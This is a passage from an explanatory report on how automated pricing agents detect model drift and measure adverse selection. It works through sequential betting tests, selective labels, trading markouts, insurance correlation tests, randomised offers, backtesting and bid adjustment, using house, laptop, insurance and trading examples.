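Newer methods let the company check after every case. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the acceptance rate has risen from 50% to 73%. After each offer, the gambler's money is multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

factor = probability of the owner's answer if the rate has changed ÷ probability if it has not

With unrounded rates, an acceptance multiplies the money by 0.726/0.5, or 1.45, and a refusal multiplies it by 0.274/0.5, or 0.55. The company raises an alarm if the gambler's money reaches $1,000.

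If the rate is still 50%, the average factor is 0.5 × 1.45 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1, so the game is fair. The chance of ever reaching $1,000 is then at most 1 in 1,000. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching $1,000 would leave with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds no matter how often the company checks the total.

If the rate has risen to 73%, the logarithm of the gambler's money grows by an average of

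0.726 × ln 1.45 + 0.274 × ln 0.55 = 0.106 per offer

Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how easy the two situations are to tell apart. The number of offers needed is roughly

ln(1,000) / 0.106 = 65

The actual number typically varies by about 30 in either direction.

The test works well only if the gambler bets on roughly the right change. If the rate rises to 60% instead, the gambler's money will typically shrink and probably never reach $1,000, even though the bias behind such a rise (about 1.3 points) would halve the agent's profit per house. One solution is to split the dollar among several bets. With 25 cents on each of four possible rates, including 60% and 73%, the company would detect a rise to 73% after about 78 offers and a rise to 60% after about 410. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops a general version of such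 tests, with explicit limits on the average delay, that covers yes-or-no data such as acceptances.

### Changes that come late

The figure of 65 offers is for a gambler who starts with $1 when the change happens. Before the change, the gambler wins about half the bets, but one win and one loss together turn $1 into about 80 cents. If the company makes 200 offers before anything changes, the gambler typically has about a hundred-millionth of a cent left. Recovering the losses takes so long that the alarm comes about 280 offers after the change.

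The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy, called CUSUM, in 1954. In betting terms, someone tops the gambler up to $1 whenever the total falls below that:

new total = (old total or $1, whichever is larger) × factor

The delay is then about 65 offers, no matter when the change happens. But each top-up gives the gambler another chance at a lucky streak, so a false alarm will eventually happen. CUSUM guarantees only that the first one takes at least 1,000 offers on average, though in this example it would take more than 10,000. The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the winnings of gamblers who start at different times, instead of following only the most successful one.

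*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) compensates for the weaker guarantee with higher thresholds: 100 for a test that starts once, 10,000 for CUSUM and 1 million for Shiryaev–Roberts. Raising the threshold adds fairly little delay, since the delay depends on the threshold's logarithm. In the house example, a threshold ten times higher delays the alarm by about 22 offers.

### Testing without a known baseline

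A likelihood ratio requires the company to know what was normal before the change. It may know its usual acceptance rate, but it is less likely to know the exact distribution of its pricing errors. A conformal test martingale doesn't require that knowledge because it compares each new case with the earlier ones.

The company first gives each case a score for how unusual it is, such as the difference between a house's estimated value and its resale price. It then ranks the newest score among all n scores so far:

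p = (number of larger scores + u × number of equal scores, including the new one) / n

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If nothing has changed, the newest score is equally likely to have any rank, so p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler now bets on p instead of on owners' answers. A simple bet that errors have grown multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 if nothing has changed. If only two of the previous 99 houses had larger errors than the newest one, p is between 0.02 and 0.03, and the money grows by almost half.

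Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that these tests also react slowly to late changes. They simulated a shift of 1.2 standard deviations after 1,000 normal observations and allowed each test at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A conformal test that started only once missed the shift in all 50 runs, even after 5,000 more observations. They then divided the gambler's dollar among new starts of the test at every later moment, which keeps the 5% limit. This version caught the shift in 86% of the runs that had no false alarm, with a median delay of 37 observations.

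When the shift came after only 250 observations, the restarted test detected it in 28% of runs. With such a short history, the new cases soon outnumber the old ones and begin to look normal. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no test can both limit false alarms and be sure to detect every possible change that occurs after a fixed amount of data. A pricing agent in a new city has this problem because it has hardly any local history.

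### Separating harmful changes from harmless ones

An ordinary conformal test can raise an alarm about any change, including a harmless one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces alarms about harmless changes by giving earlier cases different weights. If cabins become three times as common among the houses a company appraises, each cabin in its records counts three times as much when the test ranks the newest error against earlier ones. The test therefore checks whether that error is unusual for the current mix of houses. A second test monitors only the features. If both tests raise an alarm, the new cases are probably too different from the old ones for reweighting to help. If only the error test raises one, the relation between features and value has probably changed.

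On three datasets, covering medical spending, bicycle hire and superconducting materials, the weighted conformal test detected a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations. An earlier method that tracked errors directly, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, took 537, 603 and 803. Unweighted conformal tests were just as fast, so the benefit of weighting is fewer unnecessary alarms.

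Oda rebuilt this method and compared it with a new one. Oda's new method measures how well a program can guess from a case's features whether the case is old or new, and then how much the guess improves when the program also sees the outcome. If the relation between features and outcome hasn't changed, seeing the outcome doesn't help. If almost all the old houses were suburban and almost all the new ones are cabins, the method reports that the two periods are not comparable.

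Oda's method raised no false alarms in 40 simulated runs and identified every change correctly, but it took 500 to 1,650 observations. The rebuilt version of Prinster and colleagues' method found a sharp change in the relation after 34 to 51 observations, but missed three of the five smaller changes when Oda set it to avoid false alarms. Oda's comparison used artificial data and few runs, and even with no false alarms in 40 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%. Still, the results suggest pairing a fast test for large changes with a slower one for small changes.

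### Waiting for resale prices

Most of these experiments reveal each true outcome immediately. Oda also tested a delay and found that it lengthened detection by the same amount. A change in the relation that took 1,300 observations to detect took 2,300 when outcomes arrived 1,000 observations late.

In the house example, the same 3-point bias that changes the acceptance rate also raises the average error on accepted deals from 4.0 to 5.3 points. A betting test on these errors needs about 83 completed resales, or roughly 90 if luck moves each resale price by about 1%. The acceptance test needs 65 answers, which isn't many fewer, but resales take much longer to arrive. A company that makes ten offers a day gets 65 answers within a week. If it resells half its houses within three months, as the early iBuyers did, it waits about two months for 90 resales, and by then it has bought about 450 more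 houses. The first houses to resell may also be the least overpriced, which would delay the alarm further.

The company still needs the slower resale test. A rise in noise from 5 to 8 points turns its profit into a loss without changing the acceptance rate, so the acceptance test can't detect it. A resale test designed to detect extra noise would find the rise after about 22 resales, because large overestimates become much more common. At ten offers a day, that takes about five weeks.

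Unsold houses can also help a little. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) reports simulations of a betting test that combined a few known outcomes with predictions for other cases. The test detected a change in the relation more often than tests without those predictions.

### When prices follow the valuation

Even resale prices can be misleading if buyers and sellers have seen the model's estimate. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, studied the Zestimate, the valuation that Zillow displays for millions of homes. They used updates to Zillow's algorithm to measure how changes in the displayed valuation affected sale prices. On average, a valuation $10,000 higher raised the sale price by $1,500.

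If α is the reliance, their model gives

average sale price = (1 − α) × true value + α × displayed valuation

A house worth $400,000 with a displayed valuation of $440,000 therefore sells for $406,000 on average. Comparing the valuation with the sale price gives an error of $34,000, although the true error is $40,000.

Malik and Manzoor argue that this can become self-reinforcing. In one of their examples, a platform's valuations of $1 million homes appear to be off by $20,000, while people's own estimates are off by $10,000. People weight the two by apparent accuracy, so their reliance on the valuation starts at 20%. This pulls sale prices towards the valuation and makes it look more accurate, so people rely on it more. Reliance settles at 50%. The valuation then appears to be off by only $10,000, but its true error is still at least $18,700. If the valuation had been somewhat more accurate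 initially, reliance would have risen to 100%. Every house would then sell for exactly its displayed valuation, and the measured error would be zero.

Malik and Manzoor found evidence for the model's two main assumptions, that valuations affect sale prices and that recent sales affect later valuations, but they haven't shown that a real market behaves as the model describes. The model also assumes that people believe the platform's claims about its accuracy. When Zillow updated its algorithm in June 2021, the average measured error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%, but the range displayed around each valuation widened. Malik and Manzoor think the earlier ranges may have been too narrow.

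A company that resells houses really does receive the extra $6,000, but that money can hide a worsening model. Suppose the true error on accepted deals rises from 4.0 to 5.3 points while buyers' reliance on the company's published valuations rises from zero to 25%. The measured error is then 75% of 5.3, or about 4.0, so it appears unchanged. If reliance had stayed constant, the measured error would have risen in proportion to the true error.

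The company's own purchases can also feed back into its model. Malik and Manzoor found that when a home sold for $10,000 more, the valuations of about 25 similar homes rose by at least $2,000 each. If a company overpays by $20,000 and its model treats the purchase as an ordinary sale, it could add $4,000 to its offers on 25 other houses. Leaving its own purchases out of the training data would prevent this. Reducing the influence of displayed valuations is harder, because every remedy Malik and Manzoor consider involves showing the valuations to fewer people.

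### False alarms and seasons

With enough data, a test will detect differences too small to matter. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice. Even a large change can be harmless, as when acceptances rise because owners have become willing to take a larger discount.

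Seasonal changes are a common cause of such alarms. For example, families who want to move before the school year starts might accept more offers in early summer than in winter. A company could compare each month with the same month a year earlier, but it would need several years of data to know how much one summer normally differs from another.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) instead treats a range of behaviour as normal. Suppose the company treats any acceptance rate up to 55% as normal. The gambler then compares 73% with 55%, the highest normal rate, rather than with 50%. The false-alarm limit of 1 in 1,000 holds for every rate in the normal range, but the average delay rises from 65 offers to about 106. If the company tolerates rates up to 60%, the delay is about 200 offers.

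The agent can also cause false alarms by changing its own offers. If it raises its margin from 5 to 6 points, the acceptance rate should fall from 50% to 42% even if the market hasn't changed. A betting test can allow for this by using a separate expected rate for each offer. This requires a reliable estimate of how acceptances depend on price, which the company can get by varying its offers in experiments.

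### Counterparties who know about the test

A dealer who sells a company thousands of used laptops can keep the company's acceptance rate steady, which separate homeowners can't easily coordinate to do. Using the same figures as in the house example, suppose the company's estimates become 3 points too high. A dealer who accepted every worthwhile offer would accept 73% of them, and the company would lose 0.3% per purchase. If the dealer accepts only the most generous 50%, the acceptance test detects nothing, but the average overestimate rises to 7 points and the company loses 2% per purchase, making its total loss almost five times as large. The dealer gives up some smaller profits but can go on selling at inflated prices until the company checks what the laptops are worth.

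Tests on features have the same weakness. Rabanser and colleagues say their method is not a defence against worst-case attacks, because someone who knows which summary a test compares can change the data without changing the summary. A rival could also send a company hundreds of strange enquiries to trigger an alarm, hoping the company will then stop buying.

Counterparties who adapt can also undermine the mathematical limit on false alarms. Prinster and colleagues corrected an early version of their theory because the limit requires that a new case not depend on the order in which earlier cases arrived. A seller who watches the company's latest offers and waits for a run of generous ones breaks this condition. The simple betting test on acceptances has a looser requirement. Its bets stay fair as long as the expected acceptance rate for each offer is right given everything that has happened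 so far. But if sellers have started timing their sales, the company's old records no longer show what that rate should be.

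## Measuring how strongly counterparties select against the agent

An agent with an up-to-date model can still lose money to its counterparties. In the earlier house example, the estimates are right on average and nothing has changed, so a sequential alarm has nothing to detect, yet selection takes most of the agent's margin. This loss needs a measurement of its own:

cost of selection = average error on accepted deals − average error on all offers

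For the house buyer, this is 4.0 − 0 = 4.0 points.

### Outcomes the agent never sees

The agent normally finds out what a house was worth only if it buys the house. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how far a model can go wrong if it learns only from accepted cases. Its example, put in terms of loans, has two kinds of applicant, all of whom would repay. The lender starts by accepting only one kind, which makes up 10% of applicants. Its model is so simple that predicting a 90% chance of repayment for one kind means predicting a 10% chance for the other. Training on all applicants would leave both predictions at 50%. Training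 only on the accepted loans makes the model as certain as its settings allow that the other 90% of applicants would default. The lender therefore keeps rejecting them and never gets the repayment data that would show the prediction is wrong.

A common remedy is to fill in the missing outcomes with predictions learned from the known ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses this method and notes that nobody can calculate a model's average loss from selective data without a further assumption. The method assumes that houses that look identical in the data have the same average value whether or not their owners accepted. When sellers are informed, the accepted houses are probably worth less. Predictions learned from them would make the refused houses look just as overvalued, so the cost of selection, which the agent wants to measure, would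 appear close to zero.

A safer approach is to calculate a range. Valdrighi and colleagues use the true outcome where they have it and the worst plausible outcome elsewhere. For the house buyer, if a is the acceptance rate,

error on all offers = a × error on accepted deals + (1 − a) × error on refused offers

Suppose the agent knows only that its average error on refused houses is between −15 and +5 points. If sellers accept half of its offers and its average error on those is 4 points, the average error on all offers is between −5.5 and 4.5, and the cost of selection is between −0.5 and 9.5, which is too wide a range to be useful. But if four-fifths of the refused houses later sell to other buyers, and the agent's estimates for those were 4 points too low on average, the range for the cost of selection narrows to between 3.1 and 5.1.

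### Houses that sold to somebody else

Public sale records make this possible for houses, at almost no cost. The agent looks up each refused house a few months later, adjusts the sale price for general price growth since the offer, and compares it with its old estimate. It does the same for the houses it bought. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups (at the usual 5% level), it needs roughly

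deals in each group = 16 × (standard deviation of the errors ÷ difference)²

If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points between two groups takes about 100 houses in each group. Comparing one group with a fixed figure takes about 50 houses.

Accepted and refused offers have to be measured against the same benchmark. Inman's *Do iBuyers make fair market offers* (2019) compares the refused Zillow offers described earlier, which averaged 99.8% of the eventual sale price, with purchases by Zillow and Opendoor, whose median price was 98.6% of an independent algorithm's valuation. On these figures, the accepted offers were less generous, which is the opposite of adverse selection. But a valuation algorithm can't detect a noisy street any better than an iBuyer can, so it will overvalue the same houses and make the accepted offers look less generous than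 they were.

The estimate from resale prices is different. The companies resold houses for a median of 3.3% more than they had paid, or 2.4% after subtracting general price growth. Zillow spent about $12,000 on repairs per house, which is 4.4% of the article's typical price of $270,000. If repairs raise a house's value by exactly what they cost, a company with Zillow's repair bill paid about 2% too much. A company with Opendoor's repair bill of 2% to 2.5% paid about the right price. Zillow also told Inman that its figure used gross offers, which may not be comparable with final purchase prices. Even the direction of the gap is therefore uncertain.

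Owners who refused an offer and then failed to sell are missing from such comparisons, and their houses may be the ones the agent overvalued most. With cheap goods, an agent can avoid the problem by overpaying on purpose. If it picks 20 laptops at random from those that sellers have already asked it to price, and offers 10% more than its estimate for each, nearly every seller will accept. At $400 a laptop, the agent overpays by about $800 in total and learns the error on all its offers to within about a percentage point.

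### Markouts

A dealer in shares or currencies doesn't have to wait for a resale, because the market price a few seconds later shows whether a trade was a mistake. Zhai (2026), in *Public Trader Identity*, calculated markouts for trades on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange that publishes every order together with the wallet address it came from:

markout = q × (price ten seconds later − price just before the trade) ÷ price just before the trade

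The price is the midpoint between the best bid and ask, and q is 1 if the customer bought and −1 if the customer sold. If a customer buys when the midpoint is $100.00 and the midpoint then rises to $100.03, the markout is 3 basis points in the customer's favour. Zhai averaged the markouts of each wallet with at least 100 orders over ten days in July 2026, giving larger trades more weight, then checked the same wallets over the next ten days.

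The tenth of the 2,314 wallets with the highest markouts averaged 2.56 basis points in the first period and 2.20 in the second. The tenth with the lowest markouts went from −1.13 to 0.27, so those wallets' apparent lack of skill was mostly bad luck. The top tenth also accounted for 31% of the value traded by customers in the first period, so a dealer could not refuse them without losing a lot of business.

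When Hyperliquid's price differed from the price on other exchanges, only 41% of these wallets' orders were on the side that would profit from the gap, compared with 58% for the bottom tenth. So the wallets were not just exploiting prices that lagged behind other exchanges, and a dealer whose quotes matched those exchanges exactly would probably still have lost money to them.

Markout also depends on the delay after the trade. The top wallets' average markout rose from 1.25 basis points after half a second to 2.11 after ten seconds and was still high after five minutes. If it had faded, their own orders would probably have pushed the price up only briefly. Longer delays also add noise. If price changes are independent, detecting the same markout takes 30 times as many trades at five minutes as at ten seconds. For a markout of 2 basis points and a ten-second standard deviation of 10, that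 means 6,000 trades instead of 200.

*Detecting Toxic Flow* (2023) points out that an uninformed client's trade can turn out badly for the dealer by chance, so a single bad markout doesn't show that the client was informed. A general price rise also makes every buyer look well informed. Zhai corrects for this by subtracting the average markout of other wallets that traded the same coin in the same minute. If a client's markout is 3 and the others' average is 2, the adjusted markout is 1. This subtracts too much when several informed clients trade at once, because each one's markout raises the average subtracted from the others'.

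A dealer who calculates markouts from its own side should compare them with half the spread rather than zero. Prices move in minimum steps called ticks, and a dealer who buys at the best bid usually pays half a tick less than the midpoint. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore gives about half a tick as the expected markout when there is little adverse selection.

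On an exchange like Hyperliquid, an agent can score future customers before quoting any prices. Elsewhere, it can trade the smallest possible amounts and keep a record for each customer, though a customer with several accounts can get a new record with each one. A laptop buyer can score its suppliers in a similar way by following the market price of each model for a few weeks. That would show which suppliers sell just before prices fall, but not which ones sell laptops with failing batteries.

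### Do people who buy more cover claim more?

An insurer has no market price to consult, but it can learn something from how much cover its customers choose. In 2000, the economists Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié proposed testing whether, among customers offered the same terms, those who buy more cover also claim more. Maliar and Salanié (2024), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance with Deep Learning*, repeated the test on 6,333 French drivers who had held a licence for a year or less.

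| Cover | Drivers | Drivers with an at-fault claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party only (the legal minimum) | 3,998 | 302 | 7.6% |
| Comprehensive | 2,335 | 132 | 5.7% |

People with more cover claimed less, but this isn't yet evidence of anything, because the two groups differ in ways the insurer already charges for, such as age, region and type of car. The test therefore works with the covariance among drivers with the same characteristics x:

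C(x) = P(comprehensive and claim) − P(comprehensive) × P(claim)

For all drivers together, this is 0.0208 − 0.3687 × 0.0685 = −0.0044, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.036. An insurer can make the adjustment by using the characteristics it sets prices on to fit two models, one predicting who buys comprehensive cover and the other predicting who claims, and then checking whether their errors are correlated. Maliar and Salanié used a neural network for the predictions and found correlations very close to zero in every group they examined, as Chiappori and Salanié had with simpler methods.

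A correlation close to zero can still matter to an insurer. Detecting a correlation of r requires about 8/r² customers, so with a sample of 6,333, an insurer would usually detect a correlation of 0.035 but not one of 0.02, which requires 20,000. Among these drivers, a correlation of 0.02 would mean that those with comprehensive cover were about one percentage point more likely to claim, a difference equal to roughly a seventh of the average claim rate.

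Moral hazard also produces a positive correlation, since people with more cover have less reason to be careful. *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011) adds that people with a low excess (the part of a loss they pay themselves) report small losses that others wouldn't bother to claim for. The paper suggests counting only accidents that drivers would report whatever their excess, such as those involving several cars. A zero correlation is ambiguous too, because moral hazard can cancel out advantageous selection.

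*Asymmetric Information* (Finkelstein, 2025) reports that riskier people tend to have more cover in health insurance and annuities, but not in life or long-term care insurance. An insurer therefore can't assume that a result from one product applies to another.

Other agents can use the same test if their counterparties choose the size of a deal. An agent buying laptops could let dealers sell it up to ten units at the quoted price and check whether those who sell all ten deliver worse laptops than those who sell two. The test adds no expense because it uses records the agent already keeps, but it needs a few thousand deals.

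### Randomised offers

An agent can learn more by varying its offers at random. Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen, in *Estimating Welfare in Insurance Markets Using Variation in Prices*, observe how an insurer's average cost changes as the price changes. For customers who buy the same policy, they fit

cost of customer = γ + δ × price + chance

If δ is positive, a higher price leaves the insurer with customers who cost more to insure, which is adverse selection. A negative δ means advantageous selection. Moral hazard can't produce the slope by itself, because everyone in the comparison has the same cover.

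Real markets sometimes provide the variation. Finkelstein describes a study by Panhans of health insurance in Colorado in 2014, when premiums changed abruptly at boundaries drawn by regulators. Panhans compared neighbouring postal areas on either side and found that a 1% higher premium was associated with about 0.8% higher medical spending among the insured.

A house buyer can vary its margin. Suppose it tosses a coin for each house and subtracts either 4 or 6 points from its estimate instead of the usual 5. With the figures from the earlier example, it would find:

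| Margin | Offers accepted | Error on accepted deals | Profit per house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 3.38 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 50% | 3.99 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 42% | 4.65 | 1.35 |

Without selection, raising the margin from 4 to 6 would add two points of profit. Here it adds only 0.73, because the error on accepted deals rises by 1.27. The slope δ is 1.27/2, or about 0.64. The agent correctly values, on average, the houses of owners who accept at a margin of 4 but refuse at 6, so the sellers it loses by offering less are better than the ones who stay.

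If luck moves each resale price by about 1%, the agent needs about 100 resales in each group, or roughly 400 offers, to detect this difference. If luck moves them by 5%, it needs about 340 resales in each group. Using margins of 3 and 7 would cut the number to about a quarter. A general fall in prices affects both groups, so the agent can't easily mistake it for selection. The agent should randomise by house rather than by enquiry, since an owner who can ask twice will take the better offer.

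Lenders have a harder problem, because a high interest rate may both attract riskier borrowers and make any borrower more likely to default. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2016) describes a 2003 experiment that separated these effects. A South African lender mailed 57,533 former clients a loan offer at a randomly chosen rate, and 4,348 of them eventually borrowed. A computer then gave 41% of the borrowers a lower rate than they had agreed to, as a surprise.

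Some borrowers had therefore accepted a high rate but paid a low one. Comparing their default rate with that of people offered the low rate from the start measures selection, because both groups pay the same rate. Comparing it with that of people who accepted the high rate and had to pay it measures moral hazard, because both groups accepted the same offer. If 12% of the borrowers whose rate was lowered defaulted, compared with 10% of those offered the low rate and 15% of those who paid the high rate, selection would account for two percentage points and moral hazard for three.

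Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence of moral hazard and weaker evidence of selection. The weaker evidence doesn't show that selection was unimportant. Distinguishing a 12% default rate from a 10% rate takes about 3,900 borrowers in each group, almost as many as were in the whole experiment.

### Counting rival bidders

An agent that bids against others should sort its wins by the number of bidders. If errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the earlier formula predicts an average overestimate of 2.8 points with two bidders and 5.8 with five. The agent would need about 27 wins in each group to detect the difference. If it is no better than its rivals, it wins half of the two-bidder auctions and a fifth of the five-bidder ones, so it needs nearly 200 auctions in total.

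The agent's average error on its wins also depends on what its rivals know. A single rival who knows the exact value and subtracts the same margin raises that error from 2.8 points to 4.0, because the agent then wins only when it has overestimated. The agent could compare its wins against local firms that inspected the house with its wins against other algorithms, but it would need about 165 of each.

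The number of rival bidders depends partly on what they know about the item, and this can hide the winner's curse. If informed bidders stay away from a house with damp walls, the agent wins it against little competition and still overpays, which makes crowded auctions look safer than they are. Before risking money, the agent can record the bids it would have made in public auctions, note which would have won, and look up the later resale prices.

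### Testing on past data

A company will usually want to test its agent on old records first, and the common mistake is to replay the agent's forecasts but not the counterparties' decisions. Suppose the agent's errors on four houses were +6, +2, −3 and −5 points. They average zero, so if the agent offers 5 points below each forecast, the test shows an average profit of 5 points per house. But if owners accept a discount of at most 5 points, only the first two houses would have sold. The error on those averages 4 points, which leaves an average profit of 1. The replay needs a rule for each owner's decision, such as accepting any offer no more than 5% below the house's later sale price. The agent's records of past refusals can help set that percentage, and it is worth trying several.

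DeLise (2024), in *The Negative Drift of a Limit Order Fill*, shows how much this matters for a market maker. Tests of trading strategies often assume that customers arrive at random, so that a dealer earns half a tick per trade. DeLise ran a simple strategy on a simulator connected to the live market in US Treasury futures. In 10,000 seconds, the price fell by a tick about 173 times, and a waiting order to buy almost always traded when that happened. In the other 9,827 seconds, it traded only 1.8% of the time, or about 177 times. About half of the purchases therefore came with an immediate loss of one tick. If U, M and D are the probabilities that the price rises, stays the same or falls, and R is the chance of a trade when it doesn't fall,

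average price change per purchase = (R × U − D) ÷ (D + R × (M + U))

DeLise's formula gives −0.48 ticks, and the strategy's actual average was −0.45, so it lost almost the whole half-tick. Not all of these losses involve a better-informed trader, since ordinary price falls also trigger waiting orders, but a realistic test has to include every loss.

Lalor and Swishchuk (2024), in *Market Simulation under Adverse Selection*, found that between 66% and 89% of a simple strategy's trades in four futures contracts came just before the price moved against it. They then tested a standard market-making strategy with and without such trades. It did reasonably well when customers arrived at random and much worse when price moves triggered trades. The size of the drop is less certain, because they set the chance of a harmless trade at 20% to match their earlier results. That was far too high for Treasury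 futures. Only 17% of the trades in that test were harmful, compared with 89% on the live simulator, so the test still overstated the strategy's performance.

The replay must also use only information that the agent had at the time. If a house sale agreed in May reached the public records in July, an offer dated June 1 can't use it. Even small delays can matter in fast markets. When Zhai delayed all the data by 0.3 seconds, a standard forecast explained 6.4% of one-second price variation, down from 10.9%. Zhai also used three successive periods to score the wallets, fit the forecasts and test them, so that no result could influence the data used to produce it.

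Old records can't show how counterparties would have responded to the agent. Sellers may share information with each other, or send it the houses that other buyers have rejected. A company can check for this by making a few hundred real offers and comparing the error on accepted deals with the error the replay predicted. If the real error is clearly larger after adjusting for general price changes, the sellers probably know more than the company assumed in the replay.

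## Deciding whether, at what price and how much to commit

Once an agent has measured how strongly counterparties select against it, it can use the result before it commits money to a trade. It can offer less, pay for more information, change the terms of its offers or limit how much it buys, though sometimes the best decision is not to trade.

### Pricing as if the seller had already accepted

The agent should base its offer on what the item would be worth if the seller accepted, or if the agent won the auction. Suppose an agent estimates that a house is worth $400,000, with an error of up to $40,000 in either direction. It bids against four equally well-informed rivals, and all five bidders subtract the same margin from their estimates. By the earlier formula for uniform errors, the winner overestimates by an average of $26,700. If the agent wins, the house is therefore worth about $373,000,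 and the agent has to bid less than that to make money. The house would be worth about $380,000 if the agent won against two rivals and $369,000 if it won against seven, so an agent that doesn't know how many rivals it has should use the lower end of the range.

When an informed owner decides whether to accept, the correction the agent needs depends on its offer. Take the earlier case in which owners accept offers down to 2% below their house's value and the agent's noise is 5%. With a margin of 5 points, the error on accepted deals is 6.1 points, so the agent loses 1.1 points on each house it buys. If the agent raises its margin to 6.1, it still loses money, because the owners who accept the lower offer are those whose houses it has overvalued even more, and the error rises to 6.9.

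| Margin | Offers accepted | Error on accepted deals | Profit per house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| 5 | 27% | 6.1 | −1.1 |
| 8 | 12% | 8.4 | −0.4 |
| 10.9 | 4% | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| 12.7 | 1.6% | 12.5 | 0.2 |

The agent breaks even only at a margin of almost 11, when it buys one house for every 27 offers. To find the most profitable margin, consider a slightly higher offer. The agent pays a little more to every owner who would have accepted anyway, and gains a few owners who were just short of accepting, on each of whom it earns u. The two effects balance when

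h((m − u)/s) = s/u

With u = 2 and s = 5, the best margin is 12.7. The agent then earns about $850 on each $400,000 house it buys, but only $14 per offer. If preparing an offer costs more than $14, the agent should make no offers. It should also make none if repairs, fees and interest come to 2% of the price or more, because no owner sells for more than 2% below value. If owners accept a 5% discount, the best margin is 6.5 instead of the original 5, and the profit per offer rises from about $2,000 to $2,300.

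A manager who sees acceptances fall from 50% to 27% can restore the 50% by cutting the margin from 5 to 2, but this raises the loss per house from 1.1 points to 2.0. The agent also buys almost twice as many houses, so its total loss more than triples.

### When more information is worth its cost

Suppose owners accept a 5% discount, the agent keeps its original margin of 5, and every house is worth about $400,000. The agent makes about $4,000 on an average accepted offer, but 32% of accepted offers lose money, and those lose an average of $10,500. An inspection that revealed the true value before the agent was committed would let it withdraw from all of them. So the inspection is worth up to

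32% × $10,500 = about $3,300 per accepted offer

An inspection that caught only half of the bad deals, whatever their size, would be worth about $1,700. Inspecting after the owner accepts makes sense because half of the owners refuse, and the agent doesn't have to inspect their houses.

The agent must get a second valuation before making an offer, so it pays for one on every house. If the second valuation is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, averaging the two cuts the noise from 5% to 3.5%. With the best margin in each case, the profit per offer rises from $2,300 to $4,400, so the second valuation is worth up to $2,100. If owners accept only a 2% discount, the profit rises from $14 to $130, so a $500 valuation would cost more than it adds. Better information is worth much less in this second market, even though adverse selection does more damage there, because even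 a well-informed buyer has little to gain.

Buying two valuations based on the same sales records is poor value in either market. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces the noise only from 5% to 4.7%.

Waiting can also help. If new sales data due next week would cut the noise from 5% to 4%, the profit per house would rise from 1.0 to 1.8 points at the same margin. Waiting would be more profitable unless more than 44% of the owners sold to somebody else in the meantime. That limit would be lower if owners of good houses left first, because they can find another buyer most easily.

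For an AI agent, the cost of information includes its own computation. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models small budgets of real money to buy data for financial research. Claude Fable 5.2, which gave the best answers, spent an average of less than one cent per question on data and $2.20 on computation. An agent that uses this much computation to decide on a $5 purchase can easily spend more on the decision than it saves.

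### Terms that return risk to the informed side

An agent can also leave the price alone and make the owner bear some of the cost of a bad deal. Suppose the owner has to repay the shortfall if the house later sells for less than the agent paid. If owners accept the same offers as before, the agent's average profit rises by $3,300 per house, the same gain as from a free and perfect inspection. If the owner repays half the shortfall, the agent gets half that gain. The repayment should exclude losses from a general fall in prices, since owners don't control the market and will want compensation for insuring the agent against it.

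Warranties can also make sellers reveal what they know. The agent might offer $400,000 if the owner agrees to pay for any hidden flaw that appears within a year, or $392,000 without that promise. An owner who knows of a $10,000 flaw will take the $392,000, while an owner who is confident in the house will take the $400,000. The agent pays $8,000 less for the flawed house without having to find the flaw.

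A deductible, or excess, works the same way in insurance. In the earlier example of two risk groups, $8,000 of cover for a $10,000 accident leaves a $2,000 deductible, which costs low-risk customers an average of $100 a year and high-risk customers $300.

These terms work only if the agent can enforce them. Erlei and Meub note that it is often impossible to prove that an expert was fraudulent or negligent, and a seller may have disappeared or spent the money. Holding back part of the payment until the warranty ends is safer for the agent, but it deters sellers who need cash.

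Conditional offers have a similar cost. Suppose an inspection costs $500 and owners dislike the uncertainty enough to accept a discount of only 4% instead of 5%. At a margin of 5, the profit per offer is then about $2,050, compared with $2,020 for an unconditional offer without an inspection, so the one-point smaller discount removes nearly all the benefit of making the offer conditional.

The easiest protective term to add to an offer is an expiry time. Suppose an agent offers the current market price of $400 for a laptop, and the market price typically moves by 1% a day. The seller's right to see how the price moves before accepting is worth about $1.60 if the offer lasts one day and $4.80 if it lasts nine. The agent can always renew the offer at an updated price. But very short deadlines may favour professional dealers, who already know what their goods are worth and can answer at once.

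### How much to buy before the results arrive

An agent should limit the number of purchases whose outcomes it doesn't yet know:

maximum unresolved purchases = loss the company can bear ÷ plausible loss per purchase

If a company can bear a loss of $1 million and might be overpaying by $8,000 a house, it should hold no more than 125 houses whose results it doesn't yet know. Results take about 90 days to arrive, so it can buy about 1.4 houses a day. The house-buying company that made ten offers a day and bought five houses would have to cut its purchases by almost three-quarters.

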